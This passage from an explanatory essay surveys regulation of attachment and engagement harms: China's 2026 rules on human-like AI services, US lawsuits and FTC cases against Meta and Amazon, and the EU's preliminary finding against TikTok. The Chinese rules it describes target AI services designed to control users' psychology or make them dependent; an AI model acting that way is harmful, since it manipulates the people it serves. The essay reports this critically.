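China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, address attachment more directly. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 prohibited providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make them dependent. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave. Such rules can address a gradual effect because they treat dependence itself as a harm, even without financial loss. By early October 2026, the rules had been in force for less than three months, so there had been little time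 to see results.

They also illustrate Kulveit's point about moving the problem elsewhere. A government that decides which attachments are unhealthy gains some control over its citizens' emotional lives. In a state that already censors chatbots, this protection against the strongest form of the worry may make the weakest form, control by rulers, more likely.

In the United States, most of the pressure has come from lawsuits and consumer protection. More than forty states sued Meta in October 2023, claiming that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep young people hooked. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, has had more success with narrower complaints. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle charges that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. The case concerned screens and buttons that officials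 could examine and customers who knew they had lost money, so the commission did not have to prove that Amazon had changed what those customers wanted.

The EU's Digital Services Act may be better suited to slow changes, because it doesn't require an injured person to come forward. It requires the largest platforms to assess each year whether their services pose serious risks to the public, including to mental well-being, and to reduce those risks. It also gives approved researchers a way to get the platforms' data. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken this law through addictive design features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. The finding is an accusation that TikTok can answer, and it carries no penalty.

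Even here, the Commission was looking at compulsive use, which users often regret. To detect a change that users had come to approve of, a platform would have to keep some of them on an older or simpler version for years and compare what the two groups wanted. Platforms already run such comparisons to measure engagement, so the obstacle is more commercial than technical. A regulator could require platforms to ask users what they want as well, and to publish the answers.
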